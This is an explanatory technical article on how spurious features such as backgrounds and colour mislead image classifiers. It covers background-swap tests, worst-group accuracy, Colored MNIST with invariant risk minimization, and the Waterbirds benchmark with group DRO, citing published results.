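# Background-Swapped Images and Group Benchmarks for Spurious Correlations

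## What these tests measure and how worst-group accuracy is computed

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "waterbird". Developers train it on a large set of labelled photographs and usually judge it by its test accuracy, the share of correct labels on photographs held back from training. A classifier can score well by relying on the background instead of the object. If nearly all the ducks in a collection are swimming, a program that detects water will find most of the ducks. Researchers have built test sets, or benchmarks, to detect this problem. Some contain images of objects pasted onto backgrounds where they seldom appear. Others divide photographs into groups, including some where the object is outside its usual surroundings, and measure accuracy on each group separately.

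Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through the commercial tagging service Clarifai. For a cow in a pasture, the top label was "Cow", with a confidence of 0.99, followed by "Pasture" and "Grass". For a cow on a beach, the top five labels were "No Person", "Water", "Beach", "Outdoors" and "Seashore", none of which names an animal. A few chosen pictures cannot show how often this happens, but they suggest that Clarifai may have relied partly on the grass to identify the cow in the pasture.

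### Why ordinary test accuracy cannot reveal the cue

An ordinary test would probably have missed the problem, because developers normally make the test set by splitting one collection at random, so any coincidental pattern in the training set also appears in the test set. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images of the same kind. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned to rely on position.

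At least three rules fit the original images: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three pass the original test. More test images of the same kind would make the score more precise but would not distinguish between the rules, because that requires images for which the rules give different answers.

A *cue* is any property of an image that helps predict its label. The *core feature* is the cue that the designers want the classifier to use, such as the bird itself. A *spurious feature* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means, such as the water behind the bird. The statistical link between a spurious feature and the label is a *spurious correlation*.

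The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines "spurious" relative to the task. If someone wanted to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's own features would be spurious. A spurious correlation need not be false or accidental, and even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time on water) from those created by how people collected the pictures, for example if only the waterbird photographs carried a photographer's signature. Unlike the signature, water remains useful in most places outside the dataset, so it is harder to say that a classifier is simply mistaken to use it.

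### From groups to a single number

A *group* is the set of examples that share the same label and spurious feature. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. A *minority group* is rare in training because its spurious feature conflicts with its label. The minority groups here are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

For a classifier $h$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, average accuracy is the share of correct answers:

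$$\mathrm{Acc}(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Applying the same formula to the $n_g$ images of one group $g$ gives that group's accuracy, $\mathrm{Acc}_g(h)$. *Worst-group accuracy* is the smallest of these, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, write it out:

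$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{wg}}(h)=\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Taking the minimum of the group accuracies gives a lower bound on average accuracy for every possible mixture of the groups, as long as accuracy within each group stays the same. This is because average accuracy is the mean of the group accuracies weighted by each group's share of the images, and a weighted mean can never fall below its smallest term. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use the same argument, stated for losses, to justify training on the worst group's loss instead of the average (group DRO). The bound covers only the groups that the benchmark defines. Worst-group accuracy is also noisy, because the lowest score tends to come from a small group that happened to get hard photographs.

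Some papers summarize group results differently. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports average accuracy over all minority-group images and, separately, over all majority-group images. It warns that the majority figure can be highly misleading, since a classifier can score well on those images by using the spurious correlation alone. This minority-group accuracy is not the same as worst-group accuracy, because one minority group may have much higher accuracy than the other, and the worst group may not be a minority group.

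### A worked example

A hypothetical test set has 10,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of them. A background-only rule labels every photograph with water in the background "waterbird" and every one with land "landbird". An object-only rule uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time in every group, since some birds are small, blurred or half hidden.

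| Group | Photographs | Background-only rule | Object-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 4,750 | 100% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on land | 250 | 0% | 90% |
| Landbirds on land | 4,750 | 100% | 90% |
| Landbirds on water | 250 | 0% | 90% |
| **Average accuracy** | 10,000 | 95% | 90% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 0% | 90% |

Ordinary training looks only at the average. Its technical name is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), and it selects the classifier with the lowest mean loss $\ell$ (a penalty for wrong answers) over the training examples:

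$$\hat{h}=\arg\min_{h}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i)$$

If every error has a loss of 1, the background-only rule has a total loss of 500 and the object-only rule has a total loss of 1,000, so ERM selects the background-only rule of the two. It would select the object-only rule if the background matched less than 90% of the time.

Giving the classifier both cues does not help here. The two rules disagree on 1,400 of the 10,000 photographs. The background is right in 950 of those, which are the tenth of the 9,500 matching photographs where the bird is misread, and the bird is right in the other 450. Following the background therefore still gives the highest average accuracy, and it still gets every minority example wrong. A classifier could beat 95% only if it could also tell from the picture when the bird cue was reliable, as in a sharp close-up, and follow the bird in those cases.

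The example depends on the core feature being noisier than the spurious one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists this among the reasons models learn shortcuts, but ERM can also end up with the spurious feature just because it is easier to learn. A simple data model from Li and colleagues shows how signal strength can matter. In their model, the core feature always equals the label, while the spurious feature agrees with the label with probability $\rho$ and has its strength set by a constant $B$. If each image is assigned to the class with the nearer average, every minority example is misclassified once $(2\rho-1)B^2$ exceeds 1. At $\rho=0.95$ that happens when $B$ passes about 1.05, so a spurious signal about 5% stronger than the core signal is enough. A neural network is not a nearest-average rule, so this illustrates the effect but does not predict how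 a network will behave.

Real networks can also memorize their training images. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on composite bird pictures with the same 95% match, and it reached 100% accuracy on the training images even in the worst group. On held-out images, it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. Worst-group accuracy therefore means little unless it is measured on images that are new to the model. The 60% is far below the average but well above the 0% that a pure background rule would score, so the network was evidently using some information from the birds, though we can't tell how much from the score alone.

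"Average accuracy" in such results also depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues gave each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in the test set, so that the rare groups would have enough images to measure. To compute the average, they weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the *training* data. In the worked example, the background-only rule gets 95% with that weighting but would get 50% with a plain average over four equal groups.

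### Two ways to build a test

One way is to control the training data. Designers plant a correlation, or find a dataset that already contains one, then train a classifier on it and measure accuracy on groups where the correlation no longer helps. Because everyone trains on the same data, this is a good way to compare training methods. *HSFM* (2026), for instance, explicitly aims to raise worst-group accuracy on such data. It builds on an earlier observation that a network's features can remain informative even when ERM does poorly on minority groups. For example, a network that fails on waterbirds in a forest may still have the information it needs to recognize them. A low score is therefore often due to the decision rule on top of the features.

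The weakness of this design is that the designers choose the strength of the correlation. Testing a classifier trained on data where 95% of the images have a background that matches their label shows how that training method handles a correlation of that strength, but not how much a model that people use depends on backgrounds.

Background-swap tests change the test images but not the training. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto other backgrounds, and tested classifiers that had never trained on such composites. Their main measure, the *background gap*, is accuracy when the new background comes from another picture of the object's own class minus accuracy when it comes from a random class. With two equally common classes, the background-only rule from the worked example would score 100% on same-class backgrounds and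 50% on random ones, a gap of 50 points. The object-only rule would have no gap.

The test compares two sets of composites, rather than composites with the original photographs, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. These flaws may cause classification errors whatever the new background shows. Both sets have them, so subtracting one set's accuracy from the other's largely removes their effect. The comparison is close to a controlled experiment, with the same objects on different backgrounds. It can establish that a given model depends on backgrounds, but not which feature of its training caused this, and composites may still cause behaviour that natural photographs would not.

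### Work before 2019

Vision researchers have not always treated the background as a source of error. Torralba and Sinha (2001), in *Contextual Priming for Object Detection*, complained of the opposite, that most recognition systems threw useful evidence away. They split the evidence for an object $O$ into local features $v_L$, from the place where the object might be, and context features $v_C$, from the scene around it:

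$$P(O\mid v_L,v_C)=\frac{P(v_L\mid O,v_C)}{P(v_L\mid v_C)}\;P(O\mid v_C)$$

The last factor is the probability of the object given the scene alone. To estimate it, Torralba and Sinha used 2,400 annotated pictures. Their system summarized each picture by the coarse layout of its edges and textures, then predicted whether it contained people, furniture, vehicles or vegetation without searching for any of them. The predictions were right 82% of the time overall, and 95% of the time on the half of the pictures where the system was most confident. The system also predicted people in an empty kitchen, which Torralba and Sinha counted as an error, but they noted that such predictions mostly suited the scene.

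People also use context to recognize objects. In their 2007 review, *The role of context in object recognition*, Oliva and Torralba report a general consensus that viewers detect objects faster and more accurately against a consistent background. They also cite experiments suggesting that earlier findings reflected biased guessing rather than better perception. Some use of the background is therefore normal, and probably sensible when the object is blurred or far away. It becomes a problem when the background overrides the evidence from a clearly visible object.

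By 2011 there was good evidence that classifiers' scores on one image dataset did not carry over to others. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on each of six popular datasets and tested them on the other five. Mean average precision, a score out of 100 for ranking the right pictures first, fell from 53.4 on the home dataset to 27.5 on the rest. They suggested several likely causes, including the choice of scenes, photographers' habits, inconsistent labels and the selection of pictures without cars. Backgrounds could be part of several of these, but the experiment could not separate them.

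Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, isolated the background. They took ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, blacked out a box covering each object, and trained AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, on what was left. The network named the missing object correctly 14.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. When the classes were merged into 127 broader ones, the network scored 41.65% and human volunteers scored 18.36%. When both saw only the object, the humans scored 81.25% and the network scored 75.32%.

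This shows that backgrounds carry a lot of information about labels, but not that a normally trained network uses it. An AlexNet trained on whole photographs scored only 3.83% on the blacked-out pictures, though that figure may understate its use of background because a large black rectangle is unusual input for such a network. The rectangle also reveals the size and shape of the missing object. Xiao and colleagues later found that a network trained only on objects, with the backgrounds blacked out, reached about 23% on background-only pictures, where guessing would give 11%. They attributed this to the visible outline of the box.

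Beery and colleagues used natural photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. Each camera records nearly the same background for months, and no photographer chooses the shot. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest and tested it both there and at nine new locations in the same region. Its error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the difference. The data are still used to test how well models transfer between places, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

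They also repeated the test on pictures cropped to the animal. Errors fell sharply, to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones, which suggests that the surroundings had been hurting accuracy. Yet the relative increase from familiar to new locations grew from 115% to 140%. Crops still contain some background, and lighting and camera angle also change with the location. The experiment therefore measures how much a classifier's error rises at new locations, but not how much of that rise comes from the background.

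## Colored MNIST: when the misleading cue predicts better than the intended one

In camera-trap photographs, several cues change at once. But Colored MNIST is a synthetic dataset whose designers decide exactly how well each cue predicts the label. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues made it for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The digit's colour is the misleading cue, like the background in a photograph.

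### Building the dataset

The task is to tell low digits (0–4) from high digits (5–9). Arjovsky and colleagues processed each image in three steps:

1. They gave it the label 0 if the digit was low and 1 if it was high.
2. They flipped that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
3. They coloured the digit to match the final label (green for 0, red for 1), except that with some probability they used the other colour.

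The probability in step 3 depends on the *environment*, meaning a batch of data collected under one set of conditions. It is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. Colour therefore agrees with the label in 80% and 90% of images in the two training environments, respectively, but in only 10% of test images.

A classifier that recognises every digit predicts the correct label 75% of the time in all three environments, because a quarter of the labels contradict the digit. One that uses only colour is right 85% of the time across the two training environments but 10% of the time at test.

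Colour depends on the label after the flip, so it carries information about the flips that the digit lacks. If the researchers had coloured the images before flipping the labels, colour would have agreed with the final label in only 67.5% of training images, and the digit would have been the better cue.

A classifier could also combine the two cues, which disagree on 32.5% of the training images. The digit is right and colour wrong in 11.25% of all training images (0.75 × 0.15), while colour is right and the digit wrong in 21.25% (0.25 × 0.85). Colour is therefore right in about 65% of the disagreements, so the most accurate rule always predicts the label that colour indicates. The digit affects only how confident the prediction should be. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) calculated the best prediction for a simplified version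 with one bit for the digit and one for colour. On a scale from −1 to 1, its strength is 0.89 when the cues agree and 0.31 when they disagree, still in favour of the label that colour indicates.

In terms of groups, the picture is as follows:

| Groups | Share of training images | Share of test images | Colour-only rule | Digit-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour matches label (two groups) | 85% | 10% | 100% | 75% |
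| Colour conflicts with label (two groups) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 75% |
| **Average accuracy, training** | | | 85% | 75% |
| **Average accuracy, test** | | | 10% | 75% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | | 0% | 75% |

The test environment contains the same four groups as the training data in different proportions. The digit-only rule misclassifies a quarter of every group because of label noise. For example, a red 3 with a flipped label belongs to a matching group, but the rule will get it wrong.

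### Results, and how invariant risk minimization works

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the two training environments and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
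| Random guessing (calculated) | 50% | 50% |

The ERM network behaved much like the colour-only rule. Its training accuracy of 87.4% is above 85%, the most any rule could be expected to achieve on new images of the same kind, so it had probably memorized some of the noisy labels. Its test accuracy of 17.1% is a little better than the colour-only rule would achieve. If it classified every matching test image correctly, it must also have classified about 8% of the conflicting ones correctly.

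The dataset was meant to demonstrate a training method called invariant risk minimization (IRM). The only sign in the training data that colour is unreliable is that its agreement with the label changes from 80% to 90% between environments, while the digit's stays at 75%. ERM loses this information by pooling the environments. IRM uses it by looking for a representation of the image for which the same classifier is best in every environment. A representation based on the digit meets this condition because 75% confidence is right in both environments, whereas one based on colour would need 80% confidence in one and 90% in the other.

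Checking this condition exactly is too hard for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues used an approximation:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's output and $R^e(\Phi)$ is its average loss in environment $e$. The output is multiplied by $w$, so raising $w$ makes every prediction more confident. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is a penalty that grows with how much a small change in $w$ would change the loss in that environment. A network that predicts from colour with 85% confidence is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so the penalty applies in both.

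Training on whichever of the two environments has the higher loss would not solve the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' losses, and colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both environments, so no weighting favours the digit. Group DRO can do better if its groups are defined by label and colour, because it then measures the loss separately for the groups where colour and label conflict.

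IRM's 66.9% should also be discounted somewhat because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, Arjovsky and colleagues picked its settings partly by accuracy in the test environment. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) shows how much this matters with results from DomainBed, a suite that compares training methods on seven image datasets under common rules. With settings chosen on images from the test environment, IRM averaged 67.7% on DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST and ERM averaged 57.8%. With settings chosen on held-back training images, the averages were 52.0% and 51.5%.

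This happens for the same reason that ERM fails. On held-back training images, a colour-based network scores about 85% and a digit-based one at most 75%, so anyone who selects by that score will discard the better network. Ramé and colleagues defend selection on test-environment images, arguing that a real user would label a few examples before relying on a classifier. That seems reasonable, but such a user could also discover directly that colour had become misleading.

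The approximation has a further weakness, because its penalty tests only whether rescaling the whole output would help. Kamath and colleagues found cases in their two-bit model where an unstable mixture of digit and colour passes this test. In one case, the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The approximation should ignore colour but relies on it more than ERM does, so when colour's agreement drops to 10%, its squared loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the exact form of IRM.

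### Swapping the roles of colour and digit

Kamath and colleagues also tested a flipped version, in which colour is the stable cue and the digit is the unstable one. With the original numbers, colour would agree with the label 75% of the time in training and at test, while the digit would agree 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% at test. A classifier that read every digit correctly and relied only on the digit would score 10% at test, while one that used only colour would score 75%, the best possible result.

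Both versions consist of red and green handwritten digits, and a single image doesn't show which version it belongs to. The designers decide which cue is spurious by choosing which cue's link to the label stays steady and which breaks at test. IRM is not given this information either. It favours whichever cue is stable across its training environments, so it would fail to remove an unwanted colour cue that was equally reliable in all of them.

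The two cues are still not interchangeable for a neural network, which can detect colour almost directly but needs many pixels to recognise the digit. Kamath and colleagues ran the flipped version to test how much this difference affects the results. In a network with separate branches for colour and shape, the weakness of approximate IRM was clearest when colour was the stable cue.

### Many datasets with one name

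Later researchers have changed almost every part of the original recipe and kept the name. Four versions show how far apart the results can be:

| Version | Classes | Flipped labels | Colour agrees with label in training | Colour agrees with label at test | What the score measures | ERM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 25% | 80% and 90% | 10% | Accuracy in the test environment | 17.1% |
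| No label noise | 2 | None | 80% and 90% | 10% | Accuracy in the test environment | 91.8% |
| DomainBed | 2 | 25% | Two of 90%, 80% and 10% | The remaining one | Mean over the three choices of test environment | 57.8% or 51.5% |
| Five-class | 5 | None reported | 99.5% | About 20% (no correlation) | Accuracy on the worst of 25 groups | 0.0% |

The version without label noise comes from Ramé and colleagues. A model that read the digits perfectly would score 100% on it, so colour is no longer the better cue. ERM's test accuracy rises to 91.8%, from 14.0% in their run with noise. The same network scored 95.0% on grey test images, so colour still lowered its accuracy by about three points. Most of the drop in accuracy on the original dataset therefore seems to come from the label noise, which makes colour the better predictor, and not just from colour being easy to learn. IRM scored 82.2% on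 the noise-free version, well below ERM.

DomainBed's average covers very uneven results. DomainBed uses each environment in turn as the test set, and ERM scored 71.8%, 72.9% and 28.7% with settings chosen on test-environment images. Only the 28.7% result comes from the situation that the original dataset was built to create, and it is not directly comparable with 17.1% because DomainBed uses a different network and larger images.

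*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses the five-class version, which pairs the digits (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on) and gives each pair its own colour. Only about 270 of the 54,000 training images have a conflicting colour. ERM's average accuracy is 20.1%, almost exactly the 20% that a colour-only rule would score on a test set with five equally common colours. The digit is at least as informative as colour here, but a network that already follows colour can gain only half a percentage point of training accuracy by learning the digit. That may explain why ERM does so much worse than on the two-class version without noise, though the two versions also differ in other ways.

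A score of 75% is therefore perfect on the original version, poor on the version without label noise, and close to the best worst-group results on the five-class version. Some researchers also use ten classes, one for each digit. A colour-only rule would then score 10% on a test set with no correlation, compared with 20% for five classes and 50% for two.

Versions can differ even when these numbers match, because there is more than one way to tie colour to a label. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared four:

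- **Colour follows the label.** This is the original design.
- **Colour follows the label flip.** It hints at whether the label contradicts the digit. Since the two classes are about equally common, colour says almost nothing about the label by itself, but it becomes informative once the classifier has read the digit.
- **Selection.** The researchers coloured images at random, then mostly kept those whose colour matched the label. They flipped no labels.
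- **Hybrid.** Each image's colour follows either the label or the label flip, at random.

IRM did better than ERM on all of these except the selection version, where the two performed about equally. When colour followed the label flip, IRM's error rate was 45% and ERM's was about 70%, so IRM was only slightly better than guessing.

The selection version is probably the closest of the four to ordinary photographs, where people label a picture by looking at the animal and the misleading pattern arises because some combinations of animal and background are rarer than others. If so, IRM's large advantage on the original dataset is weak evidence of how it would do on photographs. DomainBed's results on five datasets of more realistic images, including some of Beery and colleagues' camera-trap photographs, support this. IRM averaged lower accuracy than ERM on all five when settings were chosen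 on test-environment images, and on three of the five when they were chosen on held-back training images. Ramé and colleagues themselves treat Colored MNIST as a proof of concept.

Garg and colleagues used the dataset to test whether a method can find the minority groups without group labels. Their network sends training images that it classifies correctly to an "easy" branch and the rest to a "hard" branch, then trains a separate output for each. The colour of every image is known, so they could check the sorting. They found that 98.7% of the images with matching colours ended up in the easy branch for their class, and 83.7% of those with conflicting colours ended up in the hard one. Worst-group accuracy was 72.9%, compared with 78.5% for group DRO, which needs group labels for training. That gap is uncertain because group DRO's figure comes from an earlier paper and both scores vary by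 several points between runs.

They also used heatmaps to see which parts of an image each branch relied on, but left Colored MNIST out of that analysis. A heatmap can show whether a branch relied on a bird or the water behind it, but it can't separate a digit's colour from its shape because both occupy the same pixels.

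## Waterbirds: birds pasted onto the wrong backgrounds

In Waterbirds, the core feature is the bird and the spurious feature is the background, so the two occupy separate parts of the image, unlike in Colored MNIST. Sagawa and colleagues made the dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto other landscapes. It is still a standard test for methods that aim to reduce the use of spurious features.

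### Building the dataset

The birds come from CUB, a collection that *AIM* (2025) describes as 11,788 images of 200 species. Each photograph has a species name and a mask showing which pixels belong to the bird. Sagawa and colleagues turned these into composites in three steps:

1. They labelled each bird by its species. Seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) became waterbirds, and all other species became landbirds. This put some birds in the wrong class.
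2. They cut the bird out along its mask.
3. They pasted it onto a photograph from Places, a collection of scenes. Water backgrounds show an ocean or a natural lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest.

In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird got the matching background. In the validation set (used for choosing settings) and the test set, half of each kind did. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the resulting group sizes:

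| Group | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 642 |
| **Total** | 4,795 | 100% | 1,199 | 5,794 |

The three totals add up to 11,788, so each CUB photograph appears once. The test therefore compares waterbirds on land with different waterbirds on water, rather than showing the same bird on both backgrounds. The two sets of birds should be about equally hard to recognise if the scenes were assigned at random.

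Waterbirds on land are rare in the training set because only 23% of the birds are waterbirds, and only 5% of those have a land background. If a network can't identify the type of bird, its best guess without using the background is "landbird". Low accuracy on this group can therefore reflect the shortage of waterbirds as well as the misleading background.

The balanced test set makes the scores more precise. With the training proportions, it would contain only about 64 waterbirds on land, and a score of 60% would have a standard error of about 6 points. With the actual 642, the standard error is about 2 points.

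The balanced validation set is a more questionable advantage. Developers normally split off validation images from the data they have, which would leave about 14 waterbirds on land among the 1,199 validation images. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the set to get a stable comparison between training methods, and warned that tuning for worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed one.

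Sagawa and colleagues weight average accuracy by each group's share of the training set, so a network that misclassified every waterbird on land would lose only 1.2 points. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) uses the plain test average instead, because some of its training sets leave out whole groups. Averages from different papers therefore aren't always comparable, but worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on the weighting.

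### How group DRO works

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to study group DRO, which minimizes the mean loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\hat{\theta}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $n_g$ for the number of training images in group $g$. The 56 waterbirds on land count as much in this formula as the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training requires a group label for every image, but the trained network needs only the image.

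The obvious procedure would be to find the worst group at each step and train on it alone. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable, so they shift the emphasis gradually. Each group has a weight $q_g$, and the weights start out equal. A training step then goes as follows:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw an image from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that image and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size. A higher loss means a larger increase.
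3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Update the network to reduce the loss on the image, with the size of the update multiplied by $q_g$.

In practice the algorithm handles a batch of images at a time. It takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

Suppose that waterbirds on land have a loss of 2.0 and the other three groups have a loss of 0.1. The step size is 0.01, as in *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (Vilouras, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which uses a variant of the algorithm. If the losses stayed the same, then after 100 draws from each group the weight of waterbirds on land would grow from 25% to 69%, and the weight of each other group would fall to about 10%. In real training, the larger updates would reduce the loss on waterbirds on land, and the weights would start to shift towards whichever group then had the highest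 loss.

This mechanism stops working once the network fits every training image. All the losses are then close to zero, including the highest group loss, so reweighting the groups has almost no effect. A network trained to that point with ERM is already near the optimum for group DRO. Its errors on minority groups appear only on new images, which neither objective includes.

### The same network under different training settings

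Sagawa and colleagues therefore compared ERM and group DRO under three settings. All the runs used a ResNet-50 that started from pretrained weights.

- **Standard training** lasted 300 epochs (passes through the training data), long enough to fit every image.
- **Strong penalty** added a cost for large parameter values, $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$, with $\lambda$ raised from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0. This kept the network from fitting everything.
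- **Early stopping** ended training after one epoch.

| Setting | Method | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Standard | Group DRO | 97.4% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | ERM | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Strong penalty | Group DRO | 96.6% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | ERM | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
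| Early stopping | Group DRO | 93.2% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

A rule that used only the background would score 0% on both minority groups, so the early-stopped ERM network, with 6.7% worst-group accuracy, came close to using the background alone. It can't have called almost everything a landbird, because that would give a weighted average of about 77%, and its average was 93.8%. If waterbirds on land were the worst group, the network must have recognised at least 77% of the waterbirds on water to reach that average. Moving from a water background to a land background would then have cut its accuracy on waterbirds to about 7%.

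The network that scored 60.0% after standard training used both the bird and the background. By the same calculation, it recognised at least 90% of the waterbirds on water, so its accuracy on waterbirds was about 30 points or more lower when the background was land. The score doesn't show whether the network combined both cues in every picture or used the bird in clear pictures and the background in the rest.

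ERM depends less on the background after more training, plausibly because the main source of the loss changes. At first, using the background is the quickest way to reduce the loss, since it fits 95% of the training images. After that, most of the remaining loss comes from the 240 mismatched images. The network can fit those only by using the birds or by memorizing individual pictures, and the improvement on new images suggests that much of the fitting came from using the birds. Early stopping and a strong penalty both interrupt this process.

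Those same restrictions help group DRO. A network that can't fit every image will get some wrong, and the training objective determines which. Under ERM, the 56 waterbirds on land carry only 1.2% of the weight in the average loss, so misclassifying them raises it very little. Group DRO penalizes errors on this group as heavily as errors on any other. With the strong penalty, switching from ERM to group DRO raised worst-group test accuracy from 21.3% to 84.6%.

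Group DRO scored 76.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% for ERM, although Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it brings no improvement once training accuracy is perfect. In theory, the two methods share an optimum, but many different networks can fit all 4,795 images. Group DRO's weights affect training early on, before the losses vanish, and may lead to a network that relies more on the birds.

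Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum. With $C=2$, the best value they found, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training continues to focus on the small group after its measured loss has become low. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting $C$ to 4 further improved accuracy on the smaller groups but reduced it on the larger ones.

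In a final comparison, they tuned each method over a grid of penalties and stopping points and chose the run with the best worst-group validation accuracy. ERM reached 63.7% and group DRO 91.4%. A simpler method that samples each group equally often, but never adjusts the group weights, reached 88.0%. Most of the gain on Waterbirds therefore comes from showing the network the rare groups more often. The remaining 3.4 points are about twice the sampling error of the difference.

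ERM's worst-group score on Waterbirds ranged from 6.7% to 63.7% with the same data and architecture. The score depends on the training recipe and is not a fixed property of ResNet-50.

### When no training image separates the cues

All these methods depend on the 240 mismatched images. A harder version, Waterbirds-100%, has none in its training set. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,101 waterbirds on water and 3,694 landbirds on land in that set. The validation and test sets have the same group sizes as in the original Waterbirds.

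A bird-only rule and a background-only rule now give the same label for every training image. Liu and colleagues point out that renaming the two classes "water" and "land" would make the background the core feature without changing any image or numerical label. No method can distinguish the two tasks using only the images and labels, so a method needs some further information or preference to favour the bird.

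Only two groups are left, and each is an entire class, so the group label repeats the class label and adds no information. Group DRO can still correct for the shortage of waterbirds, but it has no example of a waterbird on land to learn from.

Roder and Schweighofer ran a similar experiment by removing the minority groups from the ordinary training set. The table shows worst-group accuracy in both papers:

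| Method | Extra information about the training data | Liu and colleagues, 95% | Liu and colleagues, 100% | Roder and Schweighofer, with minority groups | Roder and Schweighofer, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 64.9% | 46.4% | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | Group labels | 87.2% | 56.5% | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | Group labels for a balanced set | 89.7% | 48.2% | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| SupER | A general word for the object ("bird") | 84.4% | 79.7% | – | – |
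| Method of Chang and colleagues | Exact bird masks for all images | – | – | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | Rough bird masks for 287 images | – | – | Over 92.7% | 92.2% |

DFR (deep feature reweighting) keeps a trained network's features and retrains only its last layer, on a set with equal numbers of images from each group. It is among the best methods on the standard version, but it loses its advantage when there are no minority images to balance the set with.

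ERM scores 33% to 46% here, even though nothing in the training data rewards using the bird. That is well above the 0% of a background-only rule and the 6.7% that Sagawa and colleagues got after one epoch on the easier version. The pretrained weights probably help because they already encode features of many objects. The choice of stopping point may also help. Roder and Schweighofer stop training according to plain validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, but half the images in the standard validation set are mismatched, so selecting a network by its score on that set already selects against background use.

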